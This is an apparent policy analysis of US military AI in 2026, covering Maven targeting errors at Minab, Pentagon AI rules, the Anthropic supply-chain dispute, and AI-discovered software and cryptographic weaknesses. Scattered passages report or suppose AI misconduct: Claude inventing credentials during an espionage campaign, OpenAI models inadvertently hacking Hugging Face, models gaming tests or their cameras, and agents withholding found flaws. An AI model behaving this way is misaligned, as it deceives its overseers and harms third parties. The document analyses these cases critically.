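Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a security setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task, with suggestions from either a human analyst or an AI, and measured how far people relied on the advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to defer to it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty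 of the task and on whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.

The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the experiment can't show how often a trained targeting officer defers. But it suggests that a short course on a new tool might move users from wariness to misplaced confidence. This is relevant because Pentagon policy calls for adopting new models within 30 days of their release.

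A 1999 experiment outside the military suggests how large the effect could be. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though other instruments that they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

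The reviewers at Minab may not have had evidence in front of them that contradicted the target record. According to Semafor, satellite images showed that walls and a separate entrance had been added between the school and the base, and the school's existence was public. But a reviewer who had only the old information, and did not compare old images with new ones, would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. More time and scepticism don't help much if the reviewer checks a proposed target against the same record it came from.

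Two checks that each miss one bad target in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their errors are independent. If both rely on the same stale database, they may still miss one in ten, and a third or fourth approval based on that database adds nothing. A fleet of identical drones risks the same kind of shared failure, but here the failure includes the people approving the targets.

The model may therefore have worked as designed. The Decoder, drawing on earlier press investigations, describes flaws in the Defense Intelligence Agency's targeting databases and a delayed move to a newer one. Maven has also made errors. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, it identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are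 old, and they measure the recognition of objects in images. Perfect recognition would not have saved the school, because the system could recognise a building correctly and still have the wrong label for who was inside.

Such mistakes also happened before Maven. Crootof (2026), a law professor, compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and another that killed ten civilians in 2021. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that only copies existing procedures can make the same error faster. He thinks whether anyone checks the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides.

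The failure would have taken little effort to prevent. An analyst can check the file on a fixed building against a recent satellite image, and software can check it against a public map. Some targeting experts want software to check these files automatically against services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, and so don't get them.

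A better-aligned AI working from the same false record would probably have proposed the same building, since it would have had no sign that anything was wrong. A capable system that shared its users' aims might have checked the record's age and objected, but engineers can get that behaviour with a rule that flags any file older than a set date. If CNN's sources are right, the databases already contained warnings of that sort, and commanders passed over them.

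### What the errors cost

On the evidence so far, the Minab strike barely reduced the campaign's military effect. It used one or a few of the missiles fired on a day with more than 1,000 targets, and the campaign continued with hundreds of strikes a day for weeks.

The civilian and political harm is much greater. In July, more than two dozen senators wrote to demand the findings and called Minab the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991. The UN investigators reached a similar conclusion about a second strike the same day, in Lamerd, where they counted 22 civilians killed. Central Command has denied striking Lamerd that day. In November, Iran's ambassador told the Security Council that American use of AI was a cause of escalation and civilian deaths. No one has measured how much allied support or basing Washington lost as a result. A government that cared little about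 its reputation might accept such losses, so concern for legitimacy is a weak safeguard against these errors.

There is little sign that commanders restricted Maven after the strike. After the press reported on the target databases, the Pentagon announced an initiative for more autonomous AI. On 1 May, after a contract dispute with Anthropic, it raised the number of companies cleared to supply AI models to its most secret networks from one to eight.

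The United States may also have wasted strikes that nobody has counted. Reporters found the Minab error because children died. A missile that hits an empty warehouse because of a years-old record kills no one and prompts no inquiry, and software may log it as a target struck. If 5 per cent of the 13,000 strikes had hit places that no longer mattered, 650 would have been wasted. The 5 per cent is only an illustration, and the true figure could be close to zero. But a military that is slow to review its most notorious mistake is unlikely to know how many harmless ones it made, so the number of targets struck is poor evidence of the damage done.

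### Tempo and the result of the war

Cooper says the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours and American interests. The first day's targets included the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. In military terms, this was a considerable success, and faster targeting probably helped.

The political result was much poorer. In June, when the administration was presenting the war as over, Turse (2026), in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, judged that Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. Turse (2026), in *Trump Celebrates Achieving Absolutely Nothing in Iran*, wrote that the June settlement restored the prewar situation, with the Strait of Hormuz open and no nuclear agreement. But by late November, O'Connor reports, Khamenei's son led the country, Iranian forces were still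 striking the American military presence in the region, and the strait was effectively under blockade. Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the confrontation had probably hurt their party in the midterm elections.

Faster targeting may have stopped helping because few targets worth hitting remained. According to sources cited by Axios, Cooper had told Washington by July that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. Once planning takes minutes, a campaign is limited by its supply of missiles and aircraft and by what remains to destroy, and faster planning increases neither. It also doesn't help a government judge whether destroying the next 1,000 sites would make the enemy give in. Feldstein thinks leaders confused speed and scale with victory. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, sees the campaign as another failure of strategic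 air power, this time with AI's help.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq opened at less than half the tempo of the war on Iran and still removed the government, because it sent an army to Baghdad. Iran had no nuclear weapons to deter the attack, and the United States was far stronger. If AI-assisted targeting could not impose Washington's will on Iran, it would achieve less against Russia or China. Defenders of the technology can fairly answer that Maven was used to find and rank targets, and that presidents choose the aims of a war. The war did not test models that choose strategy themselves.

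Maven needed tighter human control than a homing drone does, because its proposals help determine whom an army attacks. Its users had to be able to see where a proposal came from and how old the evidence was, reject it, and learn afterwards what the missile had hit. They did not need an AI that shared their goals. The known failures were in the data and in the people meant to question it, and those failures harmed Iranian civilians. A flawless Maven would have spared the school, but it probably would not have changed where the war stands now.

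## The Pentagon's rules and its dispute with Anthropic

A military deals with failures like those at Minab mainly through rules. The Trump administration rewrote the American rules for military AI in the months around the war on Iran, and its documents show how much control it has decided it needs. Its dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, shows that officials were also worried about a different kind of control.

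### Speed as policy

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior officials and commanders an AI strategy for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he didn't define alignment or return to it. He may have meant agreement among offices rather than the goals of AI systems. In a speech at SpaceX that month, quoted in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), he used nearly the same words just after complaining about "staffing and committee cycles". Under either meaning, the department goes ahead before doubters are satisfied.

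Hegseth told the department's AI office to get the newest models to the forces within 30 days of public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying models. He ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days, so that vendors could not use their usage policies to prohibit something the law allows. He also gave a monthly Barrier Removal Board the power to waive any requirement not set by statute. His list of "blockers" to remove includes testing and certification, along with hiring and contracting.

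The memo also requires officials to track how fast the main projects deploy, how much people use each system and how it affects the mission. Future funding depends mainly on use and mission impact. Officials must also write benchmarks for "model objectivity", by which Hegseth meant freedom from ideological tuning, but he did not order them to count failures. These incentives give managers good reason to field a model quickly and little reason to look for its faults, unless a fault is bad enough to deter users.

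### Four properties and no mention of goals

On 5 June, President Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum whose definitions appear in the first section. In it he promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", but he did not define "decisive". He promised an advantage in AI itself, and a lead in AI models does not by itself let Washington impose its will on Beijing or Moscow.

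NSPM-11 is stricter about control than the January memo. It requires every AI system that national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to be rigorously tested to confirm this. Trump gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard test methods, and he called for an AI test range if Congress pays for one. But Small Wars Journal notes that he dropped the layers of review before deployment that the Biden administration's memorandum had required.

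*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* gives separate assessments of the policy by Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who tested automation bias. Horowitz sees "more continuity than change" in it. He and Small Wars Journal can both be right, because the policy kept its principles but dropped some of the procedure for enforcing them.

Neither the January memo nor NSPM-11 requires an AI system's own goals to match those of its users. The closest requirement is steerability. If engineers could completely shape a system's internal behaviour, they would have aligned it with whoever set the objectives. On a strict reading, then, the White House has asked for alignment by asking for steerability.

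In practice the requirement will probably be weaker, because nobody can inspect internal behaviour well enough to certify it. The video-game agent that learned to run right instead of looking for the coin would have seemed well steered until somebody moved the coin. A contracting officer can ask a vendor to show that a model follows instructions in tests, but not to prove that it would follow them when it detected no test. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, reads the standard as "steerable to the commander's intent". In his account, agencies test a system before deployment, monitor it while it runs and cut it off when it goes wrong.

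Nguyen's version is a sensible standard for a model that summarises intelligence. It is less reassuring for an agent that takes hundreds of steps an hour, because somebody has to notice a problem in time to cut the system off.

### The dispute over Claude

The Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over the "any lawful use" clause. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows the dispute through the appeals court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 27 February to accept the clause. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran while Claude was running inside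 Maven.

Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). He added the Pentagon's latest draft had made almost no progress on either limit.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. On surveillance, it warned that AI can assemble scattered, harmless-looking data into a full picture of anyone's life. On weapons, it judged today's leading models "simply not reliable enough" to run fully autonomous ones, though it wrote that such weapons might prove critical to the defence of democracy and called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to it. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability, and the Pentagon had not accepted.

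The weapons argument is based on faults in the models, so it would no longer apply if they improved enough. It also applies to only some AI weapons, because the drones in Ukraine run small vision programs, not large language models like Claude. The Pentagon objected mainly to a vendor setting the limits. Hegseth wanted models free of any vendor policy that might restrict lawful military use, which would leave decisions about what is too risky to the law and the chain of command.

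One of Hegseth's two threats would have labeled Anthropic a security risk, and the other would have treated Claude as essential to national security. Amodei called them "inherently contradictory", according to TechRadar's *We cannot in good conscience accede to their request*. They contradict each other if the risk lies in the quality of the software, but not if it lies in who controls the software, because a government can coherently think that a product is indispensable and that depending on its maker is dangerous.

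On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic sued, and the courts split. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation before it, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Two of the three judges found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk. The third judge dissented,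 according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company's lawyers argue that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even with no evidence of hostility or bad motive. They also argue that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. On 20 November, with the petition apparently still pending, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) called a rehearing likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

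### Who can change or withhold the model

In NSPM-11, controllability means that people can monitor a system and correct it. The lawsuit was about a second kind of control, the ability of the company that made a model to still change, limit or withdraw it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. NSPM-11 addresses the same concern by requiring agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although an agency head can grant waivers of up to a year.

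The worry is reasonable. When SpaceX's speed restrictions disrupted Ukrainian drone hunters in November, the missions failed even though the equipment worked as designed. A state that built its war plans around one company's model would face the same risk on a larger scale. The Pentagon had tried to reduce that risk in May by clearing eight AI companies for its classified networks.

Even with a rule against remote switches, the vendor has a great deal of influence because it trains the model. Training shapes what a model will refuse, how carefully it checks its work and what it does when instructions conflict, and no contract clause can remove those behaviors afterwards. The 30-day target adds to this influence because each new release is a material change made by the vendor, and officials must approve it quickly without being able to see most of what changed.

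The two kinds of control can also conflict. If a company discovered that its fielded model was cheating or sabotaging tasks, NSPM-11 would require it to get the government's approval before altering or withdrawing the model. Officials might approve within hours, but they would usually be deciding with less knowledge of the model's faults than the company had.

The dispute also complicates the idea of aligned AI, because alignment can mean matching the intentions of a system's makers or those of its users, and here the two differed. If Claude had refused to select human targets, Anthropic would have regarded the refusal as a working safeguard and the Pentagon would have regarded it as a product failure. Better alignment research could not have settled which of them should decide. Nguyen describes a similar open question in NSPM-11, which prevents a vendor from disabling a system but does not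 establish whether companies, the president, the courts or Congress may set the limits on its use.

The Pentagon's victory in September partly works against its own aims. Horowitz asks how the United States benefits if it is "deprived of the talent and technology" of a leading AI company. Anthropic's lawyers say the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If they are right, other vendors may not share their doubts about reliability, and the Pentagon would lose warnings it needs.

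### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon already had rules for the weapons that Anthropic's limit covered. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a version from 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets by itself once a person has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Most of Ukraine's guided drones are semi-autonomous by these definitions, while Russia's V2U appears to be autonomous.

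The directive permits autonomous weapons that meet certain conditions. Designers must build them so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. Tests must give enough confidence that a weapon will work in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, and that it will stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or ask the operator for more instructions. Operators must have a clear procedure for switching functions off. The requirement closest to alignment is that engagements be "consistent with commander and operator intentions", which testers can judge by watching what a weapon does.

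An autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these reviews, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects, such as missiles, and not people. The directive doesn't cover autonomous cyber capabilities or systems that aren't weapons, so it apparently doesn't cover a planning tool like Maven.

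Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* shows how much depends on terms the Pentagon has left vague. The United States told the United Nations in 2016 that it had deliberately left the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances. The limits of a "specific target group" are also unclear. A commander might send a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that scatters before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is uncertain whether the commander or the software selected those targets.

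A rule of this kind can also change without any engineering. Anduril says its Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still had to approve each attack. Removing that requirement would take an order and perhaps a change to a software setting. Just Security interprets current policy as authorising no offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and knows of no report that the United States has deployed any, though the Pentagon has not said so directly.

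The January memo creates two problems for the directive. A weapon needs a new review when its algorithms differ substantially from the approved ones, so frequent model updates could require repeated reviews. The review is also required by Pentagon policy, not by statute, so it seems the Barrier Removal Board may waive it. There is no public sign that the board has done so.

NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. By early December no new version had appeared in the news, and the 2023 text still seems to be in force. Work on the new Autonomous Warfare Command, which will use these weapons, is moving faster. Vincent reports that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027.

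### The rules in practice

*Artificial Intelligence*, an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined how the Pentagon applies its "Responsible AI" policy. The policy grew out of ethical principles adopted in 2020 and six tenets from 2021. The tenets cover matters such as oversight, testing and the monitoring of systems in use.

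GAO asked 10 parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each, including tools for tactical decisions and software that identifies targets. Seven respondents said they would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four said none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets. All 10 had taken at least one step towards proper governance, and nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to.

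Monitoring matters most here because it is half of what NSPM-11 means by controllability. A team that does not know whether anyone will monitor its system cannot promise to correct it. Six of the 10 had identified risks in using their systems in operations. The four that had found none are at least as worrying, because careful teams look for risks.

GAO ran the survey from June to August 2025, before the January memo and NSPM-11, so it doesn't show the results of Hegseth's policy to speed up the department. Ten projects are also too few to represent the 378 that the Pentagon had counted by February 2026, as GAO cautions.

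By February the division in charge of Responsible AI had filled three of its 10 posts, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. The council that was supposed to resolve problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for carrying out the policy, 29 remained unfinished in April. The Pentagon accepted GAO's advice to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October, according to NPR.

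The Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office has also shrunk. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) covers a GAO report from June on the cuts. Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 civilian posts to 30 in May 2025, and it had recovered to 45 by that September. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though some of those removed had finished testing or been cancelled. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked Congress in 2026 to cut the office's budget by two thirds. The office was still well below its former size when the White House demanded rigorous testing in June 2026.

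### Learning in the field or finding faults too late

Hegseth's case for speed is stronger than the phrase about imperfect alignment suggests. In November 2025 he said the Pentagon would "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". He meant that it should accept a greater chance that a system is flawed so that troops spend less time fighting without it. The January memo also argues for learning through use, with operators reporting problems within days and getting updates faster than the enemy can adapt.

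The best evidence for this comes from the war in Ukraine. Skydio went there and learned what the successor to its X2 drone needed, whereas longer testing against the old American requirements would have confirmed the wrong design.

Some faults are also too rare to show up in most trials. Suppose a guided drone attacks the wrong vehicle once in every 1,000 strikes on average. A trial of 100 firings would have about a 10 per cent chance of producing at least one such error. An army making 2,200 strikes a day, as Ukraine did in 2025, would have almost a 90 per cent chance of producing one on the first day.

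The same numbers also support a case for testing first, because in the field a rare error destroys a real vehicle, possibly with friendly soldiers in it. To learn from the error, somebody must notice it, record it and trace the cause, and after Minab the Pentagon put off its standard review of the intelligence for months. The argument for learning in the field also assumes that an army is already fighting the enemy it is preparing for. American forces are not at war with China, so a fault that only Chinese jamming or decoys would trigger could stay hidden until the first day of such a war. By then, the military might have deployed the faulty model to every unit under the 30-day target, and all the copies would fail together.

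An army that adopts AI quickly could still protect itself by keeping good records. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would create a central repository of failures and near misses, and require autonomous weapons to record how they selected their targets. It would also write the senior reviews of Directive 3000.09 into law, so that the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them. The same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the committee was not trying to slow it down. Liang considers the bill's passage uncertain, and the House committee's version is less specific and leaves more decisions to the Pentagon.

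The American rules are sufficient for guided drones and targeting software. A state can get most of the military value from such tools if it tests them, monitors them and can switch them off, whatever their goals might be. The rules do not explain how to check the goals of an agent that behaves well whenever it detects a test. For the simpler tools, the weak point is the staff who would test and monitor them. GAO found a growing risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case, and nobody has shown that an AI fault in these programmes has reduced American military power. If a fault does get through, it will first harm soldiers and civilians near the weapon. The clearest loss of capability so far came from the dispute over control, in which the Pentagon ordered its staff to stop using a model that it had just used in war.

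## Software flaws and code-breaking methods found by AI

The Pentagon has no way to check an AI's goals, but this hardly matters for some military uses because people can test what the AI produces. Finding flaws in software and weaknesses in codes is the best example, and the strongest case for the view that a state can gain power from AI without aligning it. If a state found enough of these before its rivals did, it could read their messages or shut down their equipment.

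### Testing the result instead of the AI

Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks a mathematical proof one step at a time. Suppose an AI has to prove that two even numbers always add up to an even number. It writes the numbers as 2a and 2b, where a and b are whole numbers, and then writes that their sum, 2a + 2b, equals 2(a + b), which is even. Lean accepts each line only if it follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules, so it rejects a false step whether the AI was guessing or trying to mislead its users. The users therefore don't have to trust the AI, only the checker, which is a small program that many people have examined.

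Codes and software flaws allow similar tests. If an AI produces a key, an analyst can check whether it turns an intercepted message into readable text. If the AI reports a flaw that crashes a server, an engineer can test it on an isolated copy. The robotic arm that learned to fool its camera could cheat because its trainers scored a picture of the grasp, whereas decrypting a message directly tests whether the key works.

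Quick tests also make an unreliable AI useful. If only 50 of 1,000 reported flaws are real and an automatic test takes a minute for each, one computer can find the 50 in about 17 hours. If an expert needed a day for each report, checking them all would take 1,000 working days, and the AI would probably not be worth using.

Some results are harder to test, including two that Anthropic reported in July 2026. The company said its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much stronger attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages, and a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected any system in use. The HAWK research took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

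Matthew Green, an American cryptographer, compared the HAWK and AES results on the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026). Anyone could verify the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and checking that it recovered keys and signed messages. The AES result was a subtler speed-up, which is much harder to confirm. A Lean proof can help, but Green warned that its value depends on the wording of the theorem, which often takes an expert to check. If the definition of "even" accidentally covered every whole number, Lean would still accept the proof above, but the result would be worthless.

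Tests also check only the flaws the AI reports. A model that found 50 flaws and reported 40 would pass every test. Its owner would still know of 40 real flaws, so the omission would reduce the gain without adding much danger, unless the model passed the other ten to somebody else.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Researchers and companies recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, by the French technology site Clubic. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, a share that has hardly changed. With the total doubled, a steady share would mean that attackers are exploiting about twice as many flaws as before.

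Some large companies have kept up with fixing flaws. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Elsewhere the backlog is long. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By that count, about 4 per cent had a recorded fix. The true share may be higher, since maintainers can fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger.

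Part of the reason may be that a repair is harder to check than a flaw. One successful run demonstrates a flaw, but a maintainer needs to be confident that a repair closes the hole, keeps the program working and creates no new hole, which no single run can show. An untrusted AI is therefore more useful for finding flaws than for fixing them, which for now favours attackers.

The companies that build the models are more hopeful about defence, though they could also profit from selling it. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The signatories also said that AI was already helping defenders fix weaknesses that had built up over years, and called this period "the defenders' window", according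 to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). A few days later, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Most of the 100,000 flaws are probably of no military use. A state needs an unfixed flaw in a system that its rival depends on and its own hackers can reach.

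### The weaknesses that alarmed the NSA

A weakness in a widely used encryption method could matter much more, because it may expose many systems at once. Public-key encryption, which protects messaging and web browsing, lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret over an open line. Its security depends on mathematical problems that experts believe are hard to solve, though no one has proved this. In *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, Pimpale (2026) warned in September that mathematics done by AI might break public-key encryption.

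By then the government already knew of progress in that direction. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that at least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, told officials they were advancing faster than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The talks began in the summer and stayed secret for months. One of the agencies involved was the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The administration asked the companies to pause the work.

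Accounts of the pause differ. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, Reuters' sources said all three companies had stopped at the NSA's request. They said Anthropic had been on hold since October and Google was at a standstill in November. VandeHei said it was unclear whether all three had stopped.

On 2 December, the NSA (2026) issued a press release urging the owners of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, codes designed to withstand future quantum computers. It cited AI companies' recent discoveries as well as the older worry about quantum computing, but named no affected system. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other agencies judged that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto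 (2026) reported that Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who studies cryptography, called such a warning "quite rare". Other experts stressed that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards chosen by NIST, the American standards agency. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods, but did not mention a pause. They also plan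 to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, a move they had expected to take several years.

The word "widespread" in the government's assessment allows for a narrower threat. If attacking each target took a fortune in computing power, criminals couldn't afford it, but a government might pay for a few valuable secrets. This is a guess, because nobody has publicly described the weaknesses involved.

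A finding that an attack would succeed with enough computing power is also harder to check than a working decryption, because running the attack means first paying for the computing. Researchers can try the method on smaller keys and use Lean to check a proof of how the computation required grows with key length. Both would be good evidence, but officials would still have to rely on expert judgement about the full-sized attack.

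The security of the replacement codes is also uncertain. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) explains that in late November Anthropic announced an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the problems behind codes designed to resist quantum computers. The two companies say the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to that work. Green, quoted by Willison (2026), had argued in July that this was about the best time for AI to get good at code-breaking, because the world is choosing its new codes now. Designers can still discard weak candidates, as long as AI doesn't undermine all of them.

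### When an AI acts inside a network

People can test a flaw reported by an AI before anyone relies on it, but when an AI agent is breaking into someone else's network, they cannot easily check each step before it takes effect.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a state-sponsored group had used Claude in an espionage campaign. The company found that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have obtained login details, but they did not work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

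A wrong password does almost no harm in a laboratory, but in a live network a failed login can alert the defenders and end an operation that took months to prepare. An invented result that nobody can test is worse. If an agent falsely reported that a rival's air-defence network had no backup, a commander might plan a raid that relied on the claim.

Agents can also go further than their users want, and some have done so in companies' own tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. A government could apologise for a break-in like that in peacetime, but during a confrontation between nuclear powers the victim might take it for the start of an attack.

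A state can avoid much of this by letting AI search for flaws in a sealed laboratory and leaving people to decide how to use them, but its attacks would then be slower. An agent that adapts within seconds could do more damage before the defenders react than a team that has to approve each step, so commanders in a hurry would be tempted to let the agent act on its own.

### How long the lead could last

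Rivals can find the same flaws. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, invented public-key cryptography and kept it secret, but academics published the idea a few years later. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, uses this case to show that some secrets are facts about the world, which a clever enough person or AI can discover without stealing anything. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses within months. They haven't said whether the weaknesses were the same, but they pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs".

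If a rival has a 10 per cent chance each month of finding a weakness that a state is keeping secret, the secret has a 53 per cent chance of lasting six months and a 28 per cent chance of lasting a year. With three such rivals working independently, the six-month chance falls to 15 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, and a state could expect to keep its secrets longer if it had much more computing power than anyone else.

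Secrets also leak. On 28 November, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) discussed speculation that AI companies were withholding results too dangerous to publish, and gave a reason to doubt it. Within a week, the government had confirmed that undisclosed discoveries existed, and two news outlets had reported pauses in the research. The method is still secret, but a rival that knows a weakness exists also knows that the search is worth funding. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work itself.

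The NSA is considering tighter control of cryptography research at AI companies. Reuters' sources said it might require security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at significant findings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when", a more accommodating position than Anthropic took over weapons. Washington's last attempt at comparable controls, on encryption programs in the 1990s, failed. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposes restricting the field. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that attempts to break codes make them stronger. The two companies cited Goldwasser for the point that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

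The NSA could have stayed quiet and read other countries' traffic for as long as possible. Instead, it told everyone to change their codes, which also warned Chinese and Russian officials to change theirs. Silence would have left American banks and armed forces exposed if a rival found the same weaknesses. The government's choice suggests that it doubted it could keep a code-breaking lead, or feared this exposure more than it valued the access.

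Switching to new codes will not immediately end the advantage of a state that can break the old ones. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, and new codes can't protect messages they have already copied. Owners may also have to replace some devices because the cryptography is built into the hardware. The state could therefore keep gaining intelligence from the old codes for years. This might expose spies and war plans, but it would not be enough to stop an army.

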